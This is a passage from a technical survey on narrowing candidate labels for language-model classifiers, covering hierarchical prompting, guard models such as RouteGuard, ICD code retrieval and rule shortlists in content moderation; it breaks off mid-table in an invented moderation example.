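The method also leaves many confusions in place. If a judge mixes up two categories in the same group, both are still on the short list, and if they are in different groups, it may make the same mistake in step 1. A shorter list can still remove errors caused by length itself, even when the groups aren't meaningful, as the knockout tournament of Lin and colleagues showed.

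### Flat lists, nested lists and separate steps

The most direct comparison of these layouts is *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025), which tested GPT-4o mini on scientific abstracts and product reviews. It compared three ways of presenting the same labels. One prompt listed only the lowest-level labels, and another listed the full path to each label, such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease". The third method worked down from the top level, with a separate call for each level. The abstracts had 7 fields and 136 narrower labels, and the reviews had three levels with 6, 62 and 309 labels. The table gives accuracy at the lowest level on 1,800 texts from each dataset, with either no labelled examples or 20 in the prompt.

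| Layout | Abstracts, no examples | Abstracts, 20 examples | Reviews, no examples | Reviews, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 39.3% | 43.4% | 25.7% | 39.2% |
| Full paths in one prompt | 40.1% | 41.6% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| Top-down | 40.5% | 43.7% | 43.6% | 49.0% |

On the abstracts, the layouts differ in accuracy by about as much as chance would produce. The top-down method was worse at finding the right field but better at choosing the narrower label within it, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Without examples, the top-down method chose the right field for 61.6% of abstracts, while the flat list led to the right field for 67.7%. When the field was right, the top-down method chose the right narrower label 65.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the flat list.

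On the reviews, both structured layouts did much better than the flat list, and the full paths did best. The paths didn't shorten the list, so their advantage probably came from the added parent names, since a product label can be ambiguous on its own. GPT-4o mini put 63.7% of reviews in the correct one of six top-level groups with the flat list, and 81.7% with the full paths.

This effect should be smaller for a harm policy, whose categories normally come with definitions that already contain what a parent name would add. The test also used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and every text had a right answer on the list. No published test seems to compare nested and flat layouts of the same harm policy in single-prompt classification. A safety team could easily run one by adding only the group headings and keeping the definitions and their order the same. Order matters because options listed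 early are more likely to be chosen, and Yoshimura and Kashima's printed prompts list the flat categories and the paths in different orders.

Top-down classification doesn't always use the fewest tokens. In their tests, it used 511 input tokens per review without examples, against 1,337 for the flat list and 3,354 for the full paths. With 20 examples, it used 6,473, the most of the three, because each call needs its own examples.

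### RouteGuard and GuardZoo

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test on harm data. It introduces a benchmark, GuardZoo, and a top-down guard system, RouteGuard.

GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations from nine existing safety datasets, about half of them unsafe, relabelled with 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation. They agreed completely on 20,133, and human annotators decided the other 12,327. Of the unsafe conversations, 35% violate several categories, so a system that followed only one branch would often return an incomplete answer.

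RouteGuard has a router and five specialist models, each covering one domain. The router reads the conversation and outputs a set of domains, which is empty if it classifies the text as harmless. Each selected specialist then lists the violated categories in its domain or outputs "none", and the system combines the lists. If every selected specialist outputs "none", the verdict is "safe".

The five domains are uneven. The harm domain covers five categories, including self-harm and child abuse, the social domain covers four and the cyber domain three. The agent safety and non-violent misconduct domains have one category each, so for those two the choice of domain already settles the category. (The published breakdown leaves out the fifteenth category, terrorism and organised crime.)

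Each specialist is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, and the router comes in three sizes. Mo and colleagues trained all the models on seven of the nine sources and kept a fifth of that data for testing. The table compares RouteGuard with a single Qwen3Guard model of the same size as the router, trained on the same sources.

| Router or single model | Binary accuracy, single | Binary accuracy, RouteGuard | Macro-F1, single | Macro-F1, RouteGuard |
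|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 87.41% | 86.28% | 62.65% | 67.76% |
| 4 billion | 89.17% | 89.21% | 69.93% | 70.24% |
| 8 billion | 88.99% | 89.19% | 70.54% | 70.99% |

The best single model of any kind reached a macro-F1 of 70.54%, and RouteGuard's best was 70.99%. That 0.45-point difference has little practical value. Binary accuracy hardly changed at the two larger sizes, but with the smallest router it fell by 1.1 points, even though the category scores rose. An operator who only needs to decide whether to block a message would be slightly better off with the single small model.

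The results on unfamiliar sources are more favourable. Mo and colleagues kept two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, entirely out of training.

| Model | Binary accuracy | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 83.13% | 20.55% | 34.59% |
| Single Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 81.45% | 19.23% | 23.08% |
| Single Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 84.77% | 28.93% | 46.38% |
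| RouteGuard, 4 billion router | 86.76% | 31.01% | 53.08% |
| RouteGuard, 8 billion router | 87.09% | 30.37% | 53.00% |

RouteGuard's micro-F1 is about 53%, compared with 46% for the best single model, and its binary accuracy is 2.3 points higher. The two datasets together have 6,663 conversations, so these gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test cases. But RouteGuard's macro-F1 is only about 30%, so it still handled most categories poorly on new sources. The category scores cover only conversations that are actually unsafe, so they don't count categories that a model wrongly assigns to harmless text.

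### How much of this comes from the grouping

RouteGuard uses groups, but it also has more parameters than a single model because its five specialists add 3 billion to the router. The smallest version has 3.6 billion in total, and the single 4-billion-parameter model beats it on binary accuracy and both category scores. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with only 1 billion parameters comes close, with a macro-F1 of 67.63%. At small sizes, then, a single model performs better than RouteGuard with about the same number of parameters.

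Mo and colleagues also built a version without groups, with a router and five models of the same small size. Each model was trained on all the categories and differed only in its random seed. With the smallest router, querying two of these general models gave a slightly higher macro-F1 than RouteGuard, so the five-point gain at that size doesn't depend on dividing the categories by domain. With the 4-billion-parameter router, the specialists did better than the general models, so grouping seems to help once the router is good enough.

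A third difference is specialised training. The 0.6-billion-parameter specialist for agent safety scored 94.4% within its own domain, against 80.6% for the single model of the same size. That domain has only one category, so the 14-point gain must come from concentrating on one kind of harm, not from having fewer categories to choose between. Gains were smaller in domains with more than one category, where the specialist did have a shorter list to choose from (5.5 points in the harm domain, 3.1 in cyber and 1.7 in social). At 8 billion parameters, the single model beat the specialist in the social domain by 2.4 points.

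The router has a large effect on performance. When Mo and colleagues connected the same five specialists to four simpler routers, macro-F1 on familiar sources fell to between 48.6% and 59.0%. A developer who adopts this design should therefore measure the router separately and improve it before working on the specialists.

RouteGuard's advantage was largest on the unfamiliar sources, and extra parameters don't explain it there. With the 4-billion-parameter router, the whole system has 7 billion parameters, yet it beat single models with 8 billion on binary accuracy and both category scores. The router mattered there too, since the same specialists reached a micro-F1 of only 19% to 39% with the four simpler routers. But Mo and colleagues don't report how the version without groups did on these sources. Five ungrouped models might have done as well, since combining several models often helps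 with new data. The result is good evidence for RouteGuard as a system but weaker evidence for the hierarchy. It also provides little evidence about a general-purpose judge that reads a policy from its prompt, because every model in the comparison was trained on GuardZoo's categories.

The design does make a taxonomy easier to extend. When Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one after another, single models retrained on each new domain got worse at naming categories overall. For RouteGuard, they added a new specialist each time, left the old ones unchanged and retrained the router on a 20% sample of all the data. This sample included examples from the earlier domains, which gave the router an advantage over a model trained only on the newest domain.

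### A sensitive filter before the detailed taxonomy

OpenAI also starts with a broad choice. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small classifiers first check whether content falls within a domain such as biology or self-harm. A reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, then classifies the outputs of OpenAI's models against a detailed taxonomy, and the result determines how the system responds. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power, so OpenAI doesn't run it on everything.

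Each classifier can decide about its own domain with its own threshold, so a text can enter several domains, whereas a judge asked to name the best group picks only one. OpenAI tunes the classifiers for high recall because the reasoning model can correct a false flag but never receives a text that they miss. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful texts and wrongly forwards 5% of harmless ones. If the reasoning model then catches 90% of the harmful texts it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the whole system catches 89% of harmful texts and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. The real false-flag rate would probably be higher, since the harmless texts that the classifier forwards are the ones that look most like violations.

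OpenAI doesn't report how accurate this arrangement is compared with sending every text to the reasoning model. It notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public counterpart of Safety Reasoner, so the detailed decision may not need a reasoning model when the harm is common and well documented.

*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also separates the broad decision from the narrow one, but for alignment rather than moderation: it changes how a chatbot answers risky requests. A small network takes the chatbot's internal representation of a request as input and produces two outputs. The first estimates whether the request is safe or risky, and the second gives separate scores for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. Safe requests go to the chatbot unchanged. For risky ones, the system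 adds learned instructions, some shared by all harms and some specific to the categories with high scores.

The coarse and fine heads did best on different chatbots. Of the three chatbots, Mistral had the highest coarse accuracy (89.8%) but the lowest fine micro-F1 (68.3%), while Vicuna had the lowest coarse accuracy (84.2%) and the highest fine micro-F1 (80.5%). A team that uses two steps should therefore test each step.

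The threshold for the exit also had a large effect. At first, HiRoute let a request skip the added instructions if the coarse head gave it at least a 50% chance of being safe. Raising this threshold to 95% increased the share of safe responses on a set of harmful requests from 82% to 95%, while the chatbot's accuracy on mathematics problems fell slightly, from 50.5% to 48.0%.

HiRoute also has a fallback for requests that match no category well. Mistral responded safely to 69.8% of harmful requests with only the category-specific instructions, and to 93.2% with the shared instructions added. In moderation, RouteGuard declares a text safe when the first step flags it but no category fits. An operator more worried about missed harms could instead record the text as "unsafe, category unknown" and send it to a person.

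### Searching the tree of medical codes

Medical coding has a much deeper hierarchy, so a system has more chances to make a mistake. If it makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of five levels, it reaches the right code only 59% of the time.

Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues (2023), in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models*, made an early attempt to search the ICD tree from the top. A language model read a clinical note alongside descriptions of the ICD chapters and marked every chapter that the note mentioned. It then did the same for the subdivisions of each marked chapter, and so on down to codes that a coder can assign. The test used 250 case notes with 1,767 different codes.

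| Method | Micro-recall | Micro-precision | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained on other hospital data | 0.213 | 0.225 | 0.219 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.242 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4, tree search | 0.331 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.225 |
| GPT-3.5, one prompt | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 0.206 | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.208 |

Tree search found more of the right codes, and with GPT-4 it had the best macro-F1, which gives rare codes the same weight as common ones. But more than 90% of the codes that GPT-4 assigned this way were wrong. GPT-4 often accepted several sibling codes, such as mononucleosis with complications and mononucleosis without them. Following many branches protects against a wrong early choice, but the last step then has to reject many more wrong codes.

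The single prompt contained no list of codes, so the models had to recall them. The gain from tree search therefore comes partly from seeing the descriptions, and the comparison doesn't show that top-down classification beats a flat list. The models also date from 2023, so their absolute scores are out of date.

Boyle and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4 lost on the way down.

| Level | Correct branches found | Chosen branches that were correct |
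|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 83.5% | 67.7% |
| Block | 50.1% | 32.1% |
| Category | 40.1% | 20.1% |
| Subcategory | 34.3% | 11.0% |

The largest loss came at the second level, where the share of correct branches found fell from 83.5% to 50.1%. Because a system may perform worse at a later level than at the first, a team with a taxonomy of three or more levels should measure performance at each level.

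The main objection to this kind of search is that the tree often separates categories that look alike in a text. The 39 mentions of sepsis that Motzfeldt and colleagues point to are spread across several chapters, so a model that follows only the chapter on infectious diseases can't reach the code for sepsis after a medical procedure, however well it reads the rest of the note.

A newer system keeps the tree but doesn't commit to a chapter. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, first have a language model extract short descriptions of each condition from the note. For each description, the search begins with the 200 closest matches anywhere in the ICD, so it can start in several chapters at once. It then moves down to more specific codes and keeps up to 200 candidates at each level, a method known as beam search. The score of a code *c* combines its parent's score with its own similarity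 to the description, *r*(*c*):

S(c) = 0.5 × S(parent) + 0.5 × r(c)

The influence of a starting point halves with every level. Four levels down, it contributes a sixteenth of the score, so a code with a good description can still score well despite a poor match higher up, as long as its branch has stayed among the 200.

On MDACE, this search found 73.4% of the correct codes, with about 467 candidates per note. A flat search, which ranked all codes by similarity and ignored the tree, found 70.6% with about 478. The test has 541 correct codes, so the tree search found about 15 more. After a language model checked the best candidates, the final F1 was 0.51 with the tree and 0.48 without it. Using the hierarchy helped a little, even in a system designed to avoid early mistakes.

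Harm categories can be split across groups, as sepsis can. A threat to publish someone's intimate photos unless they pay could belong under sexual content, privacy, harassment or fraud. If a policy lists it only under fraud, a top-down judge that chooses "sexual content" will never be shown the right definition. The policy's owner can list such a category in every group a judge might choose, with the same identifier each time, so that the verdict is the same whichever of those groups the judge chooses.

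## Retrieving candidate codes before the model decides

A program can also shorten the list by searching the whole taxonomy for the labels that best match the text, so the judge doesn't have to choose a branch of the tree first. In medical coding, this also means the model doesn't have to recall the codes, which early language models did badly.

### Codes from memory

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave language models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes, with no clinical notes to interpret. The test covered more than 27,000 codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used within a year. GPT-4, the best of the models, got 33.9% of the 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes exactly right, and Llama 2 got 1.5%. Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 18.5% were codes that don't exist.

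GPT-4 did much better on common codes, getting 75.5% right on a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted toward frequently used ones. Soroush and colleagues think this is because common codes appear more often in the training data. GPT-4's errors most often began after the third character, so it tended to find the right category but get the detail wrong.

These models date from 2023, and the study didn't test retrieval. A harm judge that reads its policy in the prompt doesn't have to recall anything, so this failure doesn't affect it. But the remedy that medical coders adopted also shortens the list, which could help such a judge.

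### From text to shortlist

Retrieve-then-decide has four steps.

1. Before any texts arrive, an embedding model turns the name and definition of each label into a vector. A program stores these vectors.
2. When a text arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector **t** of the same length.
3. The program compares **t** with the vector **l** of every label, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, (**t** · **l**) / (‖**t**‖ ‖**l**‖), and takes the k labels with the highest values.
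4. A language model reads the text with the definitions of those k labels and chooses among them, or answers that none applies. In some systems it reranks them instead, giving each label a score, and a program keeps the best.

Comparing vectors takes little compute, so the search can cover all 70,000 ICD codes. Motzfeldt and colleagues estimate that putting them all in a prompt would take more than a million tokens.

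A long text such as a hospital note may mention ten conditions, and a single vector for the whole note may not be close to the label for any of them. Systems for clinical notes therefore often extract short passages first, then search for labels separately for each one.

A system can also search earlier cases instead of definitions. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Mount Sinai study in which a program searched a database of more than a million emergency visits for the ten ICD codes that best matched a new visit, and language models had to choose among those ten. The hospital announced the result under the title *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*, and in September 2025 the healthcare outlet AJMC (2025) reported that the hospital was piloting the method in its records system.

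### The limit that recall sets

In a single-label task, the system is right only if the search retrieves the right label and the model then picks it:

accuracy = (recall at k) × (accuracy when the right label is on the shortlist)

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so final accuracy can't exceed recall at k, however good the model is. Suppose a safety team tries two shortlist lengths for a policy with 60 categories.

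| k | Recall at k | Accuracy when the right label is on the shortlist | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 92% | 81% |
| 20 | 96% | 87% | 84% |

The longer shortlist is more accurate overall here because it recovers more right answers than the judge loses by having extra options to choose from. If the judge's accuracy on the longer shortlist fell below about 84%, the shorter one would be better.

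The team can measure recall at k without running the judge, by counting how often the right label is among the first k candidates. It has to use real shortlists to measure how well the judge chooses from them, because retrieval keeps the wrong categories that look most like the text. That makes choosing among ten retrieved categories harder than choosing among ten random ones.

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) gives a similar limit for multi-label tasks. Suppose the shortlists contain a share ρ of all the correct labels. A model that chose perfectly from them would have recall ρ and precision 1, so micro-F1 can be at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). If the shortlists contain 90% of the correct labels, the limit is about 95%.

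The limit on macro-F1 is the average of the results from applying the same formula to each category with its own ρ. If a category makes up 1% of cases and the search never retrieves it, overall recall at k can still be 99%, but the judge will miss every case in that category. Recall at k therefore needs checking for each category, or at least for the serious ones.

### A shortlist no better than chance

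Retrieval failed badly in one of Kumar's own experiments. The test used EURLEX57K, a collection of EU laws labelled by subject, with 100 possible labels and an average of 5.3 correct labels per law. An embedding model shortlisted 32 labels for each law. The shortlists contained only 31.2% of the correct labels, so micro-F1 could not exceed 47.6% (2 × 0.312 / 1.312).

Drawing 32 of the 100 labels at random would include 32% of the correct ones on average, so the search was no better than chance. Kumar doesn't explain why, but a single vector for a long law may be a poor match for a short subject label.

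The prompted models scored only 8% to 12%, far below the limit, so the missing labels were not the only problem. The same methods scored only 3% to 11% on a different dataset, of scientific abstracts, where they considered all 54 labels with no shortlist. Fixing the search might therefore not have been enough, but checking recall at k before running any language model would have shown that the search was failing.

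### Code Like Humans

Motzfeldt and colleagues built *Code Like Humans* to follow the procedure of professional coders. It searches the alphabetical index of the ICD rather than working down the tree. The index includes synonyms and groups the entries for a condition even when the tree scatters them, as it does with sepsis. The same language model carries out all four of the system's steps, with different instructions for each.

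1. The *evidence extractor* reads the note and copies out passages that might justify a code.
2. For each passage, an embedding search finds the ten closest terms in the alphabetical index. The *index navigator* picks the terms that fit, and these lead to candidate codes.
3. The *tabular validator* reads the note, the candidate codes and the official guidelines for the relevant ICD chapter, about three pages on average. It selects a tentative set of codes.
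4. The *code reconciler* checks this set against the notes in the ICD tree, which specify, for example, that two codes exclude each other. It then produces the final list.

The index often leads to a code that is too general to assign, so the later steps also have to find the most specific version. The system needs no training on coded notes, so when the ICD changes, a hospital can replace the index and guidelines without retraining it.

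The table shows results on MDACE, the dataset of human-checked codes. All three rows use the same model, which has 70 billion parameters ("70B").

| System | Candidate codes | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, all codes in the prompt | About 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Code Like Humans, 8B model | About 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Code Like Humans, 70B model | About 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
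| Code Like Humans, 70B model | About 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| PLM-ICD | About 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| PLM-ICD | About 6,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With about 1,000 codes, the staged system raised the 70B model's micro-F1 by 0.10 and its macro-F1 by 0.06. An 8B model in the staged system did about as well as the 70B model with every code in its prompt.

Searching all 70,000 codes instead of the smaller set lowered micro-F1 to 0.32 and macro-F1 to 0.14. The smaller set contains only codes that occur in MDACE, so using it rules out some 69,000 wrong answers in advance, which a hospital could not do. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) also found lower scores with the full set of codes than with a restricted one.

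PLM-ICD, the trained classifier, kept its lead on common codes, as measured by micro-F1, though it had the advantage of training on notes from the same hospital. The largest version of Code Like Humans, which uses a 235B model, came closer on micro-F1 and scored slightly higher on macro-F1. Motzfeldt and colleagues conclude that neither kind of system is ready to replace human coders, and recommend using them as assistants.

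#### How much the shortlist contributed

Besides pruning the list, the staged system extracts evidence, supplies official guidelines and checks the answer, so the gain of 0.10 isn't the effect of pruning alone. Motzfeldt and colleagues report how the 235B version performed after each step.

| After this step | Recall | Precision | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence extractor | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
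| Index navigator | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Tabular validator | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Code reconciler | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

After the first step, the candidates included only 62% of the correct codes, so micro-F1 could not have exceeded 0.77 even if every later decision had been perfect. The later steps lost another 15 points of recall but removed most of the wrong codes. Picking the right index terms improved micro-F1 the most, from 0.12 to 0.36. The two steps that use guidelines and coding rules together added 0.07.

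In a separate experiment, the team gave the last two steps all the correct codes for a note, plus a growing number of similar wrong ones. The validator was almost perfect with no wrong codes, and both steps got worse as wrong codes were added. The team also varied what the validator could read about each code. The validator did better with short descriptions than with bare code numbers, and better still with the chapter guidelines, especially when there were many candidates. The shorter list and the guidelines therefore both help, but the study doesn't show how much of the overall gain comes from each.

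#### What the search missed

Retrieval failed for different reasons in different parts of the ICD. For cancers, injuries and external causes, the search often failed to match a passage to the right index term, even when the team gave it one that experts had marked as evidence. For mental disorders and eye diseases, the search worked well on the experts' passages, but the evidence extractor failed to copy them out.

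Many of the missed passages didn't name a current disease. They included "quit smoking", abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a history of stroke) and names of drugs such as warfarin, which suggest a condition without stating it. The evidence extractor also missed plain words such as "depression" and "anxiety". A larger k can't recover a code if the extractor misses the passage that supports it.

### Thirty-three models, one search engine

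De Almeida and colleagues tested the model's final choice of code separately, using a smaller medical classification, the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 categories. They took 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that real users had typed into a coding search engine. For each expression, an embedding search over 73,563 medical terms, each linked to an ICPC-2 code, returned between 10 and 200 results. A language model then had to pick one code or give an empty answer.

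With the number of search results that worked best for each model, 28 of 33 models scored above 0.8 on F1. A program that always took the first search result scored 0.804, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.874, so most of the performance came from the search engine. GPT-4o scored 0.43 without search results and at most 0.81 with them, barely higher than the program.

The F1 scores also look higher than the share of correct answers. Always taking the first result gives the correct answer for 294 of the 437 expressions, or 67%, but the study's formula converts this to an F1 of 0.804. The same formula implies that GPT-4.5 was correct on at most 78% of the expressions.

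Longer lists improved retrieval only slightly. The first 10 results contained no relevant code for 16% of expressions, and the first 200 contained none for 13%. Some of these expressions were too vague to have a right code. When models chose a wrong code, the search had missed a relevant one in only 16% of cases. In 49%, a relevant code was on the list and the model picked another. De Almeida and colleagues estimate that a perfect search would raise F1 by at most about 4 points.

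In the full results of the 2025 preprint by de Almeida and colleagues, the larger models didn't get worse with longer lists. GPT-4.5 went from 0.856 with 10 results to 0.874 with 100, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 0.51 to 0.13. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, even strong models lost accuracy as the list grew, but the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a search engine puts the most likely answers first, so a model's bias toward early options does less harm. De Almeida and colleagues didn't test the effect of order.

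The models also seldom gave an empty answer when no code on the list fitted, which is more worrying for moderation. In the remaining 35% of the wrong choices, the model chose a code for an expression that was too vague to have a right one. One model assigned a code to an unintelligible expression. A search always returns the k nearest labels, however far away they are. Most texts that a harm judge receives break no rule, so its shortlist will usually contain only wrong answers, and it has to reject them all.

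### Training the retriever

The systems described so far mostly use general-purpose embeddings. With enough labelled data, a team can train the retriever on the task itself. Bohra and Bohra (2026) do this in *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding*, with one network that produces vectors for patients and another that produces them for codes. The patient network combines clinical notes with laboratory results and learns how much weight to give each. The code network takes a code's description and its path through the hierarchy as input, such as "Endocrine disorders → Diabetes mellitus → Type 2". Training moves each patient's vector towards the vectors of the right codes and away from those of wrong codes, including wrong codes from the same chapter.

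On MIMIC-III, each system's answer was its eight highest-ranked codes. The retriever reached a micro-F1 of 62.4%, against 59.7% for a classifier that used the same patient data. Of the codes ranked in the retriever's top three, 66.8% were correct, compared with 62.1% for the classifier. The classifier didn't use code descriptions and combined the notes and laboratory results in a simpler way, so the gain may not come from retrieval itself.

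Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reranked the retrieved codes and wrote a short reason for each. On 2,000 admissions with human ratings of relevance, reranking raised NDCG@8 from 65% to 71%. NDCG scores an ordering, giving more credit for relevant codes near the top. The improvement would help a human coder who reads the list from the top, but Bohra and Bohra don't report whether it also made the final set of codes more accurate. They don't report recall at k either, so it isn't clear how many correct codes the retrieval step missed.

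Reranking can also shorten a long candidate list before a check that takes more computation. In *KREL*, Chen and colleagues use a language model to score each candidate code against the condition it might describe. The system then keeps a limited number of codes per note, divided about evenly among the conditions. This reduces the computation needed for the final check and prevents a condition with dozens of similar codes from crowding out the others.

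A trained classifier can supply the shortlist too. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) describes an agent that starts from PLM-ICD's suggestions. It is instructed to check each one through the alphabetical index, look for conditions that PLM-ICD missed, and never submit a code from memory. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) uses a classifier to list ten candidates and calls a language model only for selected cases. In both designs, the classifier handles common codes well but will often leave rare ones off its list.

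### One label at a time

Retrieval can also set the order in which a model considers labels, with one label per prompt. In *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025) rank the labels by similarity to the text and ask the model whether each one applies, starting with the closest. The process stops at the first yes, and the text gets that label.

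They tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| All labels and descriptions in one prompt | 4.0% | 3.0 |
| One label at a time, random order | 58.4% | 42.5 |
| One label at a time, closest first | 68.3% | 18.8 |
| Closest first, at most five labels | 73.4% | 3.8 |

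Most of the improvement came from asking about each label separately, which raised the score from 4.0% to 58.4% even with the labels in random order. Ranking the labels added another 10 points and more than halved the time. But the 4.0% from a single prompt is unusually low. The models in the study by Lin and colleagues did far better with lists of similar length, so a current judge would probably gain much less.

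The last row is also less of an improvement than it seems, because Walshe and colleagues didn't score the texts left unlabelled when the model rejected all five labels. The five-label version labelled 88.7% of texts and got 74.7% of those right, or about 66% of all texts. The version without a limit got about 67% right. Stopping after five labels therefore produced about as many correct labels and fewer wrong ones, and left 11% of texts for a person to label.

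A team can make the method stricter if wrong labels are a serious problem. On a private dataset of bank customers' questions with 61 categories, the method covered 70.7% of texts with a micro-F1 of 61.5% when the model considered up to five labels. When the model considered only the closest label and had to accept it in all five runs, micro-F1 rose to 82.2%, but coverage fell to 35.5%.

Because the process stops at the first yes, a broad category near the top of the ranking can take texts that belong to a narrower one further down. This happened with the "World News" category in a set of news articles. In a harm policy, "offensive" could take texts that belong under "threat". Asking about every label on the shortlist before choosing would avoid this but require more calls. The process is also slowest when no label applies, because the model has to reject every one before it stops. Most texts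 a harm judge classifies are harmless, so without a limit on the number of labels, it would use most of its calls on them.

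## Removing candidate rules in content moderation

If a medical coding model's shortlist lacks the right code, the model will often pick a similar one. A moderation judge can always answer that a text breaks no rule, so it may clear a text if the shortlist omits the rule that the text breaks.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) provides the data needed to measure how often this happens. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and an open-source decision model called Laya on social media posts. They separately varied whether the model read the written rules, whether it saw precedents, and which rules it could choose.

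### How the test worked

Both models return a probability for each answer the developer permits and select one. A generative judge instead writes its verdict as text and can name a rule that isn't on its list. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev's training is meant to make answers with an 80% probability correct about 80% of the time. In the tests of rule selection, the permitted answers always included "No rules broken".

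For each new post, an embedding search found the five most similar earlier posts, and the model was given these along with the decisions made on them. The shortlist contained only the rules that those five posts had broken, at most five, plus "No rules broken".

The posts came from two datasets. HateModerate has 3,302 test sentences and the 41 policies that make up Facebook's rules on hate speech. About 59% of the sentences violate a policy. PluRule pairs a Reddit comment that broke a named rule of its community with one from the same discussion that counts as compliant. In its official test of 2,829 pairs, the search could use precedents only from the training data. In a separate test of 6,371 pairs from six large communities, it could use all other pairs from the same community.

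The table shows Jev's results. Exact accuracy is the share of all texts for which Jev named the right rule or correctly answered "No rules broken". The last column for HateModerate is calculated from the other published scores.

| Test | What Jev received | Exact accuracy | Violations with the right rule named | Compliant texts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateModerate | All rules, no precedents | 29.4% | 27.6% | about 32% |
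| HateModerate | All rules and precedents | 51.6% | 54.3% | about 48% |
| HateModerate | Retrieved rules and precedents | 50.8% | 44.1% | about 60% |
| PluRule test set | All rules, no precedents | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| PluRule test set | All rules and precedents | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| PluRule test set | Retrieved rules and precedents | 58.2% | 28.7% | 87.6% |
| Six large communities | All rules, no precedents | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
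| Six large communities | All rules and precedents | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Six large communities | Retrieved rules and precedents | 71.1% | 66.0% | 76.1% |

### All rules or only the retrieved ones

On HateModerate, pruning the list changed exact accuracy by only 0.8 points, or about 26 sentences. The share of violations that Jev matched to the right policy fell by 10 points, but Jev offset this by correctly clearing more of the compliant sentences.

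On the PluRule test set, accuracy rose by 4.6 points while the share of violations with the right rule fell by a third. Half of these comments are compliant, so a model that always answered "No rules broken" would score 50%. Pruning moved Jev towards that answer. For rules about post titles, the shortlist contained the right rule for only 14.8% of violations, yet accuracy rose from 38.1% to 49.4%. For rules tied to certain days, the shortlist contained the right rule for 11.1%, and accuracy rose from 30.6% to 47.2%. (These two results come from runs with the full-length prompt. The table uses a shortened one that also fits Laya.)

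The published figures for each rule type, weighted by number of pairs, imply that the shortlist contained the right rule for about 42% of violations. Jev identified the right rule for 43.9% when given every rule, so even a perfect model choosing from the shortlists would have identified slightly fewer. Retrieving more precedents would have helped little. For about half of the violations, the training data had no example of that rule being broken in that community, so retrieval could not have shortlisted it.

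All three measures rose in the six large communities, which had far more precedents to search. Jev named the right rule for 66% of violations there, so the shortlist must have included it at least that often. The result also held in two smaller tests on these communities, when the precedents came only from the training data.

In those smaller tests, the five nearest precedents were all compliant for 8.9% of comments. This left "No rules broken" as the only permitted answer, so the system returned it without calling the model.

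The shortlist helps by clearing more compliant comments. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 comments break a rule and Jev performs as it did on the PluRule test set. With every rule available, it would identify the right rule for 22 of the 50 and wrongly flag 350 compliant comments. With the shortlist, it would identify the right rule for 14 and wrongly flag 118. An operator could also reduce false flags by keeping every rule and requiring a higher probability before flagging, but Mazzoni and Failla didn't compare the two methods.

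### How a missing rule becomes a missed violation

In an invented example, a user posts this message on a local forum: "He lives in the blue house behind the library. Someone should pay him a visit." The message breaks one of the forum's ten rules, the one against sharing private information. The five most similar earlier posts are three harmless ones about the library, an insult aimed at a neighbour and an off-topic complaint about parking. The shortlist therefore contains the rules on insults and off-topic posts, but not the one on private information.

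Suppose the model divides the probability of the removed rules among the remaining answers in proportion to what they already had.

| Permitted answer | Probability with all ten rules | Probability with the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.50 | Not available |
| Insults | 0.12 | 0.30 |
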